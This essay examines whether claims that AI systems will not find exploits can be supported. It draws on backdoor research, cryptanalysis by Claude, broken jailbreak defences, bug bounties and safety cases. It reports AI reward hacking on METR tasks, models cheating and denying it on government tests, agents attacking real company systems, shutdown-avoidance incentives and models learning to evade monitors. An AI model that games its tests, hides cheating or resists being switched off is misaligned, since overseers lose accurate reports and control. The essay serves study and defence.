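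In another experiment, an input was a trigger only if it contained all of k secret strings, with k from 1 to 10. Kaneko measured how many examples each side needed to reach 5% error, trying six sample sizes from 30 to 10,000. The typical requirements were either equal or one sample size apart, and the attacker never needed more than the defender. The defender's accuracy was also within two percentage points of the attacker's for each of three published attacks, which use sentence structure, writing style or word statistics as triggers.

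Kaneko's paper is a single-author preprint, and its lemma has demanding conditions. The defender must have labelled examples of triggers, drawn from the same distribution as the attacker's. Kaneko suggests that these could come from deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave or from investigations after an attack. The defender must also know the attacker's training procedure, apart from the secret rule, and have the resources to run it. In the experiments, a different procedure worked almost as well, but both sides still started from the same base model.

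Kaneko also tested a defender who had to find triggers using Piccolo, an existing tool that searches a model for likely ones. With one or two secret strings, this defender needed no more examples than a defender with perfect labels. With three to eight strings, the number of examples needed rose by about one step. With ten strings, most attempts failed even with 10,000 examples.

Reconstructing a verifier is also different from detecting that a model has a backdoor, and Kaneko claims only the former. Suppose an attacker poisons a model to misbehave whenever it sees a particular string of twelve random letters. A defender with a few dozen labelled triggers would soon notice the string they share. But if the defender had no triggers and could only query the model, there would be about 10¹⁷ possible strings to search, and no way of knowing in advance whether any of them had an effect.

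## What supports the claim that an AI system will not find an exploit?

Unlike someone who plants a backdoor, people who build AI systems often don't know whether their own rules and tests can be exploited, but they expect that the system will not find a way around them. If they don't name the computational problem they assume is hard, state the attacker's budget or cite a record of serious attacks, their claim that finding an exploit is intractable is untested.

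### Four meanings of the claim

Suppose a company asks an AI system to write programs, and a script grades them against stored answers. The system could earn full marks by writing good programs or by obtaining the answers. The company claims that the system will not find a way to obtain them.

The company may mean that no exploit exists. To support this, it needs a proof or check that covers everything the system can reach. Inspecting the grading script is not enough if a copy of the answers is also in the computer's memory.

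The claim that an AI system will not find an exploit may mean that the system is too weak to find one. Supporting that claim requires knowing how capable the system is when people try hard to elicit its best performance, and how much skill the exploit takes. Nobody can measure the skill required for an exploit that hasn't been discovered. The claim also needs new support whenever the company installs a better model or lets the same one run for longer.

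The claim that an AI system will not find an exploit may mean that the system will not look for one. Evidence for this has to come from situations where an exploit is easy to find. For example, the company could leave the answers in a file that the system is bound to open. If the system ignores the answers in a hundred runs, lack of ability cannot be the reason, although it may have recognised the file as a trap.

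Finally, the company may mean only that its tests found no exploit. The strength of this evidence depends on who searched, for how long, and whether they would have noticed a successful exploit.

A thousand clean runs show only that the tests detected no exploit. The company would see the same record if no exploit existed, if the system were too weak or unwilling to find one, or if the system used one and nobody noticed.

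### Compared with a cryptographic assumption

The claim looks thin beside what cryptographers demand of an assumption.

| What cryptographers ask for | Encryption based on factoring | "The system will not find a way to cheat" |
|---|---|---|
| A named problem | Find the two primes that multiply to a given number | None, since any unearned route to full marks counts |
| A distribution | Products of random primes of a stated length | None, since the exploits are whatever the builders overlooked |
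| An attacker budget | About 2¹¹² operations for a 2,048-bit key | Usually unstated |
| A reduction | Anyone who breaks Rabin's scheme can factor | None, since cheating need not solve any hard problem |
| Public attack | Decades of attempts by specialists | Often only the builders' own tests |

Unlike a cryptographer defending against a foreign intelligence agency, an AI developer runs the attacker, so it can measure the computation the attacker uses on a task and stop it at a limit. But the limit protects the developer only if finding the exploit takes more computation than the limit allows. Cryptographers can estimate the computation needed for factoring from decades of records, but developers have no data from which to extrapolate for an exploit that nobody has described.

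The claim is at least easy to refute, because anyone who finds an exploit can demonstrate it. Naor's public challenges let outsiders refute a cryptographic assumption before relying on it causes harm. If outsiders have no access to the AI system or its tests, an accident may be the first evidence that the claim is false.

### A plan that needs the search to fail

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), objects to relying on such claims at all. His rule is that designers should never put an advanced AI system and its operators in conflict. The rule appears in *Non-adversarial principle* on Arbital, a former website for explaining ideas in mathematics and AI safety.

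Arbital's *Directing, vs. limiting, vs. opposing* distinguishes three approaches for operators who don't want an AI system to use the internet. Directing means building a system that would use the internet only in beneficial ways. Limiting means building one that does not think or act in areas its designers have not yet approved, so it would not use an internet connection even if it had one. Opposing means assuming that the system would misuse the internet and trying to stop it, for example by disconnecting its computers and surrounding them with metal that blocks radio signals.

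Yudkowsky's objection to opposing an AI system with barriers starts from the idea that a system pursuing a goal searches through possible strategies. If some of those strategies would harm people, the barriers have to keep the search from finding any of them. In Arbital's phrase, the plan is that "the AI searches, but doesn't find anything". The builders can block only the routes they have thought of, while the system may consider kinds of strategy that never occurred to them. Even if they happened to block every route, they would have trouble knowing it.

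It is difficult to give an example of such an overlooked strategy. Arbital suggests that a disconnected computer might send phone signals by varying how it uses its memory, or that the system might persuade an operator to release it, but notes that neither would really be unexpected, because a person has now written both down.

The principle leads to a thought experiment called the omnipotence test. Designers ask whether their system would cause a disaster if it suddenly became all-knowing and all-powerful. If so, only its lack of power is keeping people safe.

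Directing and limiting also have serious problems, and Arbital calls putting the principle into practice a major open problem. A system cannot fetch coffee after someone switches it off, so a sufficiently capable search for ways to fetch coffee will also find ways to avoid being switched off. If the designers reward the system for having an off-switch, it may try to stop people from pressing the switch. If they make its goals depend on what its operators want, it may try to change what the operators want. It is also difficult to keep the system from taking the switch into account, since an accurate model of the world includes the switch.

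Bruce Schneier wrote in 1998 that anyone can design a cipher they cannot break themselves, and that the hard part is designing one that nobody else can break after years of trying. People who test their own barrier have the same blind spots they had when they built it.

In a 2018 post, "Robustness to Scale", MIRI researcher Scott Garrabrant proposed testing whether a design would stay safe if the system became much more capable than expected, whether it would fail gracefully if the system turned out less capable, and whether it depends on two parts of the system being about equally strong. For example, if one part proposes plans and another checks them, a proposer that improves faster may find plans that look good only because the checker has a weakness. Any argument that a system is safe because it is too weak to find an exploit fails the first of Garrabrant's tests.

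### What barriers are still good for

Yudkowsky wants developers to include the barriers. Arbital compares them to the concrete shell around a nuclear reactor. Engineers build the shell in case the core melts, but they do not plan to let the core melt and rely on the shell to contain it. Similarly, developers should disconnect an unfinished system from the internet even if they believe it would not misuse the connection.

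Ordinary software security already rests on unproven judgements about whether attackers will find exploits. Browser makers assume that their browsers have exploitable flaws, but release them anyway because they can repair flaws as people find them and because most attackers have limited skill and time. The omnipotence test would rule out every browser. A company that plans to run one AI model for a year only needs its claim that the model will not find an exploit to hold for that model during that year.

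This is a good argument for keeping barriers, but software makers have two advantages that the builders of an AI system may lack. Constant attacks from outsiders show them many of their products' flaws, and they have time to release a repair after most failures. They also can't choose whether attackers exist, whereas an AI developer starts the search itself and can decide not to run it, which is Yudkowsky's central point.

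Several barriers together may also provide less protection than they seem to. Suppose each of two filters misses one attack in a hundred. If their failures are unrelated, only one attack in 10,000 gets past both, but if the same attacks fool both, the second filter adds nothing. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested filters that try to detect malicious inputs to language models, and their attacks kept succeeding even against several filters combined. The researchers still considered such filters useful against unsophisticated attackers.

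### "Nothing easy to find"

A system's failure to find an attack can be poor evidence that it is unable to find one, as Anthropic discovered in 2026. Alongside the work on HAWK, a researcher there asked Claude Mythos Preview to improve the best attacks on versions of AES with fewer than the usual ten rounds.

At first the model would not engage with the problem. Anthropic quotes a message reporting that, on versions with five to seven rounds, the model "found nothing because there's nothing easy to find". The researcher replied that models tend to think the task is impossible and need a lot of prompting. The model then rewrote its own search instructions to look for new ideas, and came up with some that helped against six rounds. In the record of its reasoning released by Anthropic (2026), the brief for one run described the model as an "inventor" whose task was to come up with a whole new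 family of attacks.

The researcher then asked the model why it did not try seven rounds. Over three days, the model produced several hundred million tokens (word fragments). The researcher sent only three more substantive messages, none of which contained cryptography. In them, the researcher told the model to stop looking for simple attacks, not to switch to another cipher, and to aim for something worth publishing. By the end of the three days, the model had the main idea. It spent a few more days refining the attack, by which time it had produced a billion tokens at a cost of roughly $100,000.

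In the best earlier attack, from 2013, the attacker first builds a huge table of patterns that the middle rounds of the cipher can produce. The attacker then guesses nine bytes of the key, uses them to undo the outer rounds, and looks up the result in the table. A match means the guess is probably right. The model found a way to do the lookup after guessing only eight of those bytes.

A simplified example shows how that is possible. Suppose the table contains the sequence 3, 7, 12, but because of the missing byte, each number has been multiplied by one unknown number and increased by another, so the attacker sees 7, 15, 25. The gaps between the numbers were 4 and 5 and are now 8 and 10, so their ratio is still 4 to 5. If the table lists ratios of gaps, the attacker can find the right entry without knowing the multiplier or the amount added. The real fingerprint uses a more complicated kind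 of arithmetic but relies on the same idea.

A byte has 256 possible values, so skipping it leaves 256 times fewer guesses. But computing the fingerprint in the obvious way took so much work that it cancelled the saving, so the model needed further shortcuts. In *Cryptanalysis of 7-Round AES via the Algebraic Structure of its S-box*, Nasr and Carlini put the work at between 2^89.3 and 2^91.4 encryptions, depending on how one counts, compared with 2^99 before, which makes the attack about 200 to 800 times faster.

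The attack remains impractical because it requires the encryptions of 2¹⁰⁵ messages of the attacker's choice under one key. A device that encrypted a trillion messages a second would take about 1.3 trillion years to supply them.

Nobody can run the full attack, so its correctness was also hard to establish. Two researchers, neither an expert in cryptography, took nearly a month to become confident in it. They had a computer-checked proof that wrong keys would rarely produce a match, ran the complete attack on a miniature AES with a 24-bit key, and timed the steps that the full attack would repeat. Matthew Green, in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), called the result a modest improvement and doubted whether the speedup would remain if someone worked out every detail.

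Claude's early message was accurate in a sense, since an attack that takes a billion tokens to find is not easy to find. But the first runs were a poor measure of the model's ability. With more time and a few sentences of encouragement, the same model improved on the 2013 attack. A developer who stopped after the first runs could have reported truthfully that the model had tried and found nothing, but would have been wrong to conclude that it was too weak to improve on that attack.

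Attacks on other targets improved more. For LEA, a cipher for small devices, the best published attack on 13 of its 24 rounds needed 2⁹⁸ pairs of messages. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview found one that needs fewer than 2³⁰ messages and runs in under an hour on a desktop computer. The company can check this result by choosing a random key and testing whether the attack recovers it.

### Forty-four published defences

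Researchers who defend machine learning models against adversarial inputs have made many claims that attackers would fail, and other researchers have later checked those claims. Most early work concerned adversarial examples. Later work also covered jailbreaks, in which users get a language model to do something its developer has forbidden, and prompt injections, which are malicious instructions hidden in material that a model reads.

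*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes a persistent cycle in which researchers propose defences and others break them. Its account begins in 2017, when Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner evaded ten methods of detecting adversarial examples. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences accepted at a leading conference in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) attacked thirteen more in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*. Nasr and colleagues then turned to defences for language models.

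| Re-examination | Defences | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner, 2017 | 10 | all evaded |
| Athalye and colleagues, 2018 | 9 | 6 circumvented completely, 1 partly |
| Tramèr and colleagues, 2020 | 13 | all circumvented |
| Nasr and colleagues, 2025 | 12 | all bypassed |

In total, attackers got past 42 of 44 defences, though one only partly. The thirteen from 2020 are the most telling and come close to a controlled test of Schneier's remark, because nearly all their designers had already tried attacks aimed specifically at their own defence. Almost nobody did this in 2017, and only about a third did in 2018. Tramèr and colleagues still broke them, using well-known tools and simpler attacks than the designers' own. They offered the results to all the designers, and everyone who replied accepted that the attacks worked.

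A defence that does well on a fixed test can still fail against a determined attacker. In the 2025 study, Nasr and colleagues broke one defence 96% of the time, though its reported attack success rate on a standard set of attacks was 2%. They succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve defences. They also ran a competition with over 500 people. On a subset of the tasks, an automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the people collectively succeeded every time. A designer who had used only the automated search would have counted the other 31% as safe.

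These counts have limits. The researchers chose which defences to attack, although Tramèr and colleagues say they did not select them based on the results. In the 2020 study, the researchers counted a defence as broken if they reduced the model's accuracy well below what the defence's designers had claimed, even if it did not fall to zero. Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power and did not try to measure the minimum needed.

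They considered whether needing computing power could itself count as protection, and thought that needing a few days on graphics chips should not. By comparison, searching for a 128-bit key would take the fastest supercomputers trillions of years.

### Models that game their tests

The attackers in those studies wanted to break something, but an AI system may find an exploit only because it helps with the task at hand. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, scores them on programming and research tasks. Its staff tested the tasks on people and AI agents, partly to make the tasks harder to cheat on.

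METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reported that models engaged in reward hacking, which means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the test instead of doing the task. In one case, OpenAI's o3 had to write a fast program. It wrote one that found the correct answer, which the scoring software had already calculated, and returned it.

An early version of o3 cheated in 0.7% of runs on HCAST, a large collection of tasks. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research problems, cheating was more than 43 times as common, and on one of those problems METR eventually found it in every run. METR suggests that the difference may be because the model could read the whole scoring program on RE-Bench. If so, the model cheated less on HCAST partly because it could not see how the scoring worked.

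The model did not seem to misunderstand the tasks. After it had produced one plan to cheat, METR asked it ten times whether the plan followed the user's intention, and it answered "no" each time. Instructions hardly reduced the cheating. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) reports that on one task the model cheated in 80% of runs with the original prompt and 95% when the prompt asked for only the methods that the designer had intended. METR ran each prompt 20 times, so these rates represent 16 and 19 runs, and the difference may be due to chance.

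METR may also have missed some cheating. On one set of runs by an older model, it compared two methods of detecting cheating: checking suspiciously high scores and having another model read the transcripts. Together they found five cases, but only two of these were found by both methods. Any run in which both methods missed cheating would have counted as clean.

A year later, METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model, and detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. METR was trying to estimate the model's time horizon, which is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. The estimate was unreliable because it depended almost entirely on how METR treated the runs with cheating.

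| Runs in which METR detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | more than 270 hours | outside the range METR trusts |

METR normally counts cheating as failure, which is sensible for measuring programming skill. But this scoring is misleading for predicting whether a model will find exploits, because successful cheating shows that it can find them. METR did not regard any of the three figures as robust. It still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research, based on the long-term trend and on other test scores that OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI had the right to review the post before publication, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

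This was a claim that a system was too weak, and METR says it considers capability the more important limit on catastrophic risk from current models. The evidence for such claims may be getting worse. In November, METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities relevant to AI research were also becoming harder to measure.

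Models from more than one company have cheated. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks. According to *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026), all five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a security test attacked the real systems of the AI company Hugging Face.

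METR warned in 2025 that penalising a model during training whenever a monitor catches it cheating also rewards cheating that the monitor cannot detect. It cited experiments in which models learned to get around the monitor. METR applied the same reasoning to GPT-5.6 Sol, whose cheating was fairly blatant. It took some comfort from OpenAI having detected and reported the cheating, but wrote that it might become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to evade detection. On this view, finding no cheating is reassuring only if the people monitoring the model can show that they would have caught cheating it tried to hide.

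### Claims that have held

Some claims that attackers would fail have survived serious attempts to refute them. The clearest case is the full AES. Nasr and Carlini note that the best single-key attacks on all ten rounds reduce the work of trying every key by only about two bits.

The two defences that Athalye and colleagues failed to get past in 2018 both trained the classifier on adversarial examples. Aleksander Mądry and colleagues, who designed the better-known one, made a modest and precise claim, limited to small colour images in which the attacker could change each colour value by at most 8 steps out of 256. Under attack, the classifier still labelled 47% of the images correctly, compared with about 95% for an ordinary classifier that nobody is attacking. The defence did what its designers had said it would, but it left more than half of the images open to attack.

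Athalye and colleagues left two other defences untested because they came with proofs. Such proofs remain limited. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* reports that guarantees based on smoothing typically cover only changes too small for a person to notice. It also reports that training on adversarial examples works poorly for large models and does not protect against other kinds of attack.

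The best evidence for the claim that an agent will not look for an exploit is about people. METR paid human testers more for higher scores on the same tasks, which gave them a reason to cheat, but it knows of only one tester who exploited a task the way the models did. The comparison is not quite fair to the models, because people had simpler ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late, and a few used them.

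Some recent models come much closer to that standard than others. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems, measured how often models exploit a flawed scoring system across 25 scenarios. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* gives rates from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash. This range suggests that developers can reduce the behaviour considerably. But if even the 0.8% rate applied to everyday work, an agent that carried out 1,000 tasks a day would still cheat on about eight of them.

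A cheating rate measured on one set of tests may not carry over to another. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1% of Gray Swan's tests. On CheatBench, a benchmark from the non-profit Center for AI Safety, its rate was 11%, the lowest of any model listed, according to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*. The next lowest was 39%, so any OpenAI models on that list did far worse than GPT-6.2 Astra did in Gray Swan's tests, though they may have been earlier versions. Six days after publishing its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a note warning that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

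## Can an untested claim of difficulty be made measurable?

Suppose a company has run its AI system 3,000 times on its own tests and detected no exploit. The company can work out how high the rate of exploits might be, but it cannot conclude that the rate is zero.

### What clean runs can rule out

If the system uses an exploit in a share p of its runs, the chance that n independent runs contain no exploit is (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, because e⁻³ is about 0.05. At any higher rate, n runs would include an exploit more than 95% of the time. Statisticians therefore treat 3/n as a 95% upper bound on the rate when n runs contain no exploit. For 3,000 such runs, the bound is 0.1%.

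At a rate of 0.1%, 10,000 runs in real use would contain ten exploits on average, and the chance of at least one is above 99.99%. The true rate may be far lower, but the company can't tell that from the test. For a 95% chance that 10,000 real runs stay clean, it would need an upper bound of about 0.0005% on the rate, which takes about 584,000 clean test runs, or 58 times the number of real runs.

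Even the 0.1% bound assumes that the company notices every exploit. If its monitor detects only half of them, the bound doubles. It also assumes that the runs are independent. A hundred runs on each of 30 tasks make 3,000 runs, but they cannot reveal an exploit that works only on some other task. When estimating the share of tasks that have an easy exploit, n is the 30 tasks, and the bound is about 10%.

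The bound does not hold against an adversary who adapts, because it is an average over inputs like those in the test. A lock with an eight-digit code will almost certainly stay shut through 3,000 random guesses, but a burglar who has watched the owner type the code needs only one. An AI system that can read the record of its earlier attempts also does better than random guessing, since it starts run 3,001 with whatever it learned from the first 3,000. Earlier runs no longer count toward n after the introduction of a new model, a new tool or a longer time limit.

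### Paying people to attack

Bug bounties and public competitions bring in attackers who adapt, and pay them if they succeed. In many of these programmes for language models, attackers look for a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets past the safeguards on a wide range of forbidden requests.

Anthropic has tested two generations of filters against questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* describes the first test, in which participants had to get detailed answers to ten forbidden questions. HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* gives the results of the public challenge with eight levels that followed in February 2025. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* gives the figures for the newer filters. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*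 (2026) covers a separate competition in which attackers tried prompt injections against AI agents.

| Test | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's prototype filters | 183 people, over 3,000 hours | no universal jailbreak |
| Later version, February 2025 | 339 people, over 300,000 exchanges | one universal jailbreak |
| Second-generation filters | over 1,700 hours, 198,000 attempts | one high-risk vulnerability, no universal jailbreak |
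| Prompt injections, 13 models | 464 people, 271,588 chats | 8,648 successful attacks |

If each hour of attack counts as one trial, the prototype's 3,000 hours without a universal jailbreak are still consistent with a rate of one per 1,000 hours. At that rate, a thousand people each spending an hour a day could find about one a day. The version that Anthropic opened to the public was broken within a week, but it differed from the prototype, so the comparison is rough.

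Success rates from these programmes depend on what the organisers count. In the prompt-injection competition, 13% of submissions succeeded but only 3% of chats did, because people could try out an attack several times before submitting it.

Prizes affect which attacks people look for. The AI Agent Red Teaming Challenge of March and April 2025 had a prize pool of $171,800 and, according to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), rewarded the number of successful attacks, speed and being first, which favours quick attacks over ones that take months. OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered $25,000 for a single prompt that got GPT-5 to answer ten questions about biology and chemistry. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Bio Bug Bounty* (2026) raised the reward for a universal jailbreak of its newer models to $50,000. Anthropic spent roughly $100,000 on model time for each of its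 attacks on HAWK and AES, so an unclaimed $50,000 prize would not show that a search on that scale would fail.

OpenAI's programme is also private. The company selects the participants and has them sign non-disclosure agreements, and its announcement doesn't give the hours worked, the number of participants or any results. If the prize goes unclaimed, outsiders can't tell whether nobody could win it or hardly anyone tried.

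Knowing how long an attack took is more useful to a defender than knowing only whether it succeeded. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested, but jailbreaks for biological misuse took 40 times as much expert time to find on one model as on another released six months earlier. A developer can compare the expert time needed with the time a real attacker might spend, although AISI's comparison covers only two models and one kind of misuse.

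A programme may also test a different claim from the one people act on. Before Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, its own staff, government testers and private organisations attacked the safeguards for thousands of hours without finding a universal jailbreak, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. The company said at the time that someone would probably find one eventually. Within three days, the US government learned that Amazon researchers had found a narrow bypass, which got the model to identify some software flaws. The government imposed export controls, and Anthropic suspended the model for all users until the controls were lifted on 30 June. Anthropic argued that weaker models could find the same flaws. The bypass led the government to act, but it did not disprove Anthropic's claim about universal jailbreaks.

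Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that a new filter blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases but also stops more harmless requests. If a full 1% of attempts got through, each independently of the others, someone who tried 300 times would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. Anthropic says that what gets through is not detailed enough to help an attacker. It also keeps users' data for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks.

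### How success grows with effort

Even a test that finds no failures can help estimate how likely failure is. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated each question's probability of drawing a harmful answer, instead of recording only whether it drew one in a single try. They did this by asking the question many times or by reading the probabilities that the model assigned to particular words. A question that draws a harmful answer once in 100 tries and one that does so once in a billion will both usually look safe in a single test, but the first is a much stronger warning.

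These probabilities let testers forecast how often the worst question in a much larger set will draw a harmful answer. Suppose the worst of 100 questions draws one once in 10⁴ attempts, and the worst of 1,000 once in 10². The exponent has halved, from 4 to 2. If it halves again with each tenfold increase in the number of questions, the worst of 10,000 will draw a harmful answer once in 10 attempts, and the worst of 100,000 about once in three. The actual method fits a curve of this kind to the ten highest probabilities in the test.

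Jones and colleagues tested this kind of forecasting on questions about making dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 questions to forecast the worst of 90,000, their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value 86% of the time. Across all the sizes they tested, their forecasts for the worst question were too low 34% of the time, making the model seem safer than it was. They also forecast how often the instructions for a particular job would lead a model to choose options such as avoiding shutdown, though only in multiple-choice questions.

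The forecasts assume that later questions come from the same source as the test questions and that nobody adapts them to the model's answers. They also require someone to have already described the behaviour, so the method can forecast how often a model will reveal a known recipe, but not how often it will use an exploit nobody has thought of.

A system that fails a task may also succeed when given more computation per attempt. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (2026), written with the security company Irregular, each doubling of the token limit raised the success rate on hacking tasks by about the same number of percentage points. Models solved about 8% of the tasks only when the limit was raised from 10 million to 50 million tokens. AISI's *More compute, more capability* (2026) describes a simulated network attack that would take an expert about 20 hours. No model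 completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens, so a tester who stopped at 10 million would have seen only failures.

If the success rate is still rising when the test ends, the final score is only a lower bound on what the system can do. AISI found that Claude Mythos Preview was still improving at the limit of 100 million tokens. On a set of health questions, by contrast, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. Extra computation helps most where a system can check its own work, and a system looking for an exploit can often do so by trying the exploit.

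Irregular proposes calculating the cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. In AISI's tests, an attempt limited to 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average. At that price, if one attempt in 20 solves a task, each success costs about $200. Cost per success is the closest thing to the attacker budgets that cryptographers publish.

If every attempt fails, the 3/n bound still gives a minimum price. After the company has spent $3,000 on 300 failed attempts at $10 each, the success rate is at most about 1%, so a success costs at least about $1,000 on average. Supporting a minimum of $1 million in the same way would require $3 million of failed attempts. The company cannot extrapolate from smaller versions of the problem the way cryptographers do for factoring. Longer attempts may also find exploits that no number of short ones would. Claude's search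 for the AES attack took about a billion tokens, 20 times AISI's limit.

### Arguing that a system lacks the ability

Developers have to use measurements like these to decide whether to release a system. One way is to write a safety case, a structured argument, based on evidence, that the system is safe for a particular use in a particular setting. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), the British nuclear industry was the first to use safety cases formally, in 1965. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sketches a safety case for AI based on an inability argument, which claims that the system could not cause serious harm even if it tried.

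*Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) sets out steps for assessing whether a model could enable cyberattacks. The developer lists the ways the model could cause harm, derives test tasks from each, decides how to run the tests, and connects the results to the overall claim. For instance, the claim that a model cannot help a beginner take over a company's network might rest on the model's failure to take over a simulated one. Writing out the steps lets critics find gaps, such as a way of causing harm that nobody wrote a test for.

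A failed test shows that a model can't do a task only if the testers got the best out of the model. Suppose an attack would take a skilled person eight hours. With a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task, AISI estimated that the best models could complete hacking tasks that take a person about two hours 80% of the time, a quarter of the length of the attack. It also estimated that this length doubles every 4.7 months at that token limit, so a developer might expect the gap to last about nine months. But with 50 million tokens, AISI's estimate for the best models was about 14 hours, so the gap came from the token limit.

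A model may also underperform because the testers prompted it badly, as in Claude's first runs on AES, or because it is holding back. Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues imitated a model that holds back in "Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation with Password-Locked Models" (2024) by training models to do badly unless the prompt contained a password. A little more training on good answers was often enough to restore the models' full ability without the password. Testers can therefore retrain a model before they conclude that it lacks a skill. But they need examples of the skill or a reliable way to score attempts, and they may have neither for an exploit that nobody has described. A model that held back without being deliberately trained to might also respond differently to retraining.

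### Making the exploit require a forgery

A designer can sometimes replace an unknown difficulty with a known one. Suppose an AI agent writes software, and the company releases only programs that pass its tests. If the agent can edit the file of test results, it can enter a pass itself. To prevent this, the company can run the tests on a separate machine that signs each result with a private key, and release a program only if its result has a valid signature. To fake a pass, the agent would have to forge a signature, which in a typical scheme takes about 2¹²⁸ operations with the best published attack. That part of the company's security claim now specifies an attacker budget and rests on a named problem that researchers have long attacked publicly.

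The signature has to cover a hash of the exact program, or the agent can attach a genuine pass to a different one. To keep the agent from deleting failures, the machine can add to each record a serial number and a hash of the previous record, so that removing an earlier record breaks the chain. Someone beyond the agent's reach must also keep a copy of the latest record, because if the agent deletes the newest records, the remaining chain still looks complete.

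The agent could also succeed without forging a signature. It might steal the key, alter the software that checks signatures, or persuade an employee to release an unsigned program. It might also write a program that passes the tests without doing its job, and the machine would sign the result because the program did pass. When OpenAI's o3 returned an answer that METR's scoring software had already calculated, a signature on the score would have made no difference. If one in 1,000 bad programs passes the tests, the same fraction will receive valid signatures, however hard signatures are to forge.

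### Removing the exploit by proof

A proof can rule out an exploit no matter what resources the attacker has. In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) propose building advanced AI that provably meets human-specified requirements, and argue that this is the only way to guarantee safety.

Under their plan, the AI system would have to supply a proof, before acting, that its action stays within formal limits, and a much simpler program would check the proof. No one would need to understand how the system works. Checking a proof does not take great intelligence, even if finding it does, just as a proposed answer to an NP problem is quick to check. If the checking program is correct, even an extremely capable adversary cannot get it to accept a proof of something false.

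Tegmark's talk *Provably Safe AI* describes what he calls a toy example, in which a neural network had learned to add numbers by a method nobody could see. An automated tool turned the network into a readable Python program. Because no amount of testing could cover all numbers, the researchers proved that the program adds them all correctly, including those not in the training data. Tegmark also wants the law to forbid artificial general intelligence without at least a numerical limit on its risk, as it forbids selling drugs without one.

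Addition suits this method because "correct" has an exact definition. A proof about the physical world has to start from rules that describe it, and Dickson (2024) argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing close to a complete set. Even with complete rules, the paper argues, nobody could measure the starting conditions accurately enough to derive strong guarantees. For example, an engineer can prove that a program never orders a robot arm to press with more than 10 newtons, but the proof does not show that the arm's force sensor is accurate or that 10 newtons is safe for anyone in the way.

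Hatfield-Dodds (2024), in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, takes a milder position. He likes formal verification and wants it used alongside other methods, but thinks many papers overstate what it can do.

Young raises a more theoretical objection in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, reporting that even simplified versions of a system's task of verifying its own meaning are NP-complete. This objection is less damaging than Dickson's because NP-completeness concerns only the worst case, and designers can reject any design they can't verify and look for one that is easier to verify.

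Engineers have also avoided formal proofs because they take so much work. Tegmark and Omohundro predicted that AI would reduce that work, and so far they look right. Anthropic's computer-checked proof that VP ≠ VNP is one example. But Dickson's objection still stands, because making proofs easier to produce doesn't supply the missing description of the world.

For ordinary software, proofs have held up well for the parts they cover. In "Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers" (2011), Xuejun Yang and colleagues used random programs to test compilers, which translate source code into machine instructions, and reported more than 325 errors. One of the compilers, CompCert, came with a computer-checked proof that its main stages translate correctly. In about six processor-years of testing, they found no wrong translation in those stages. The errors they did find in CompCert were in parts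 the proof did not cover.
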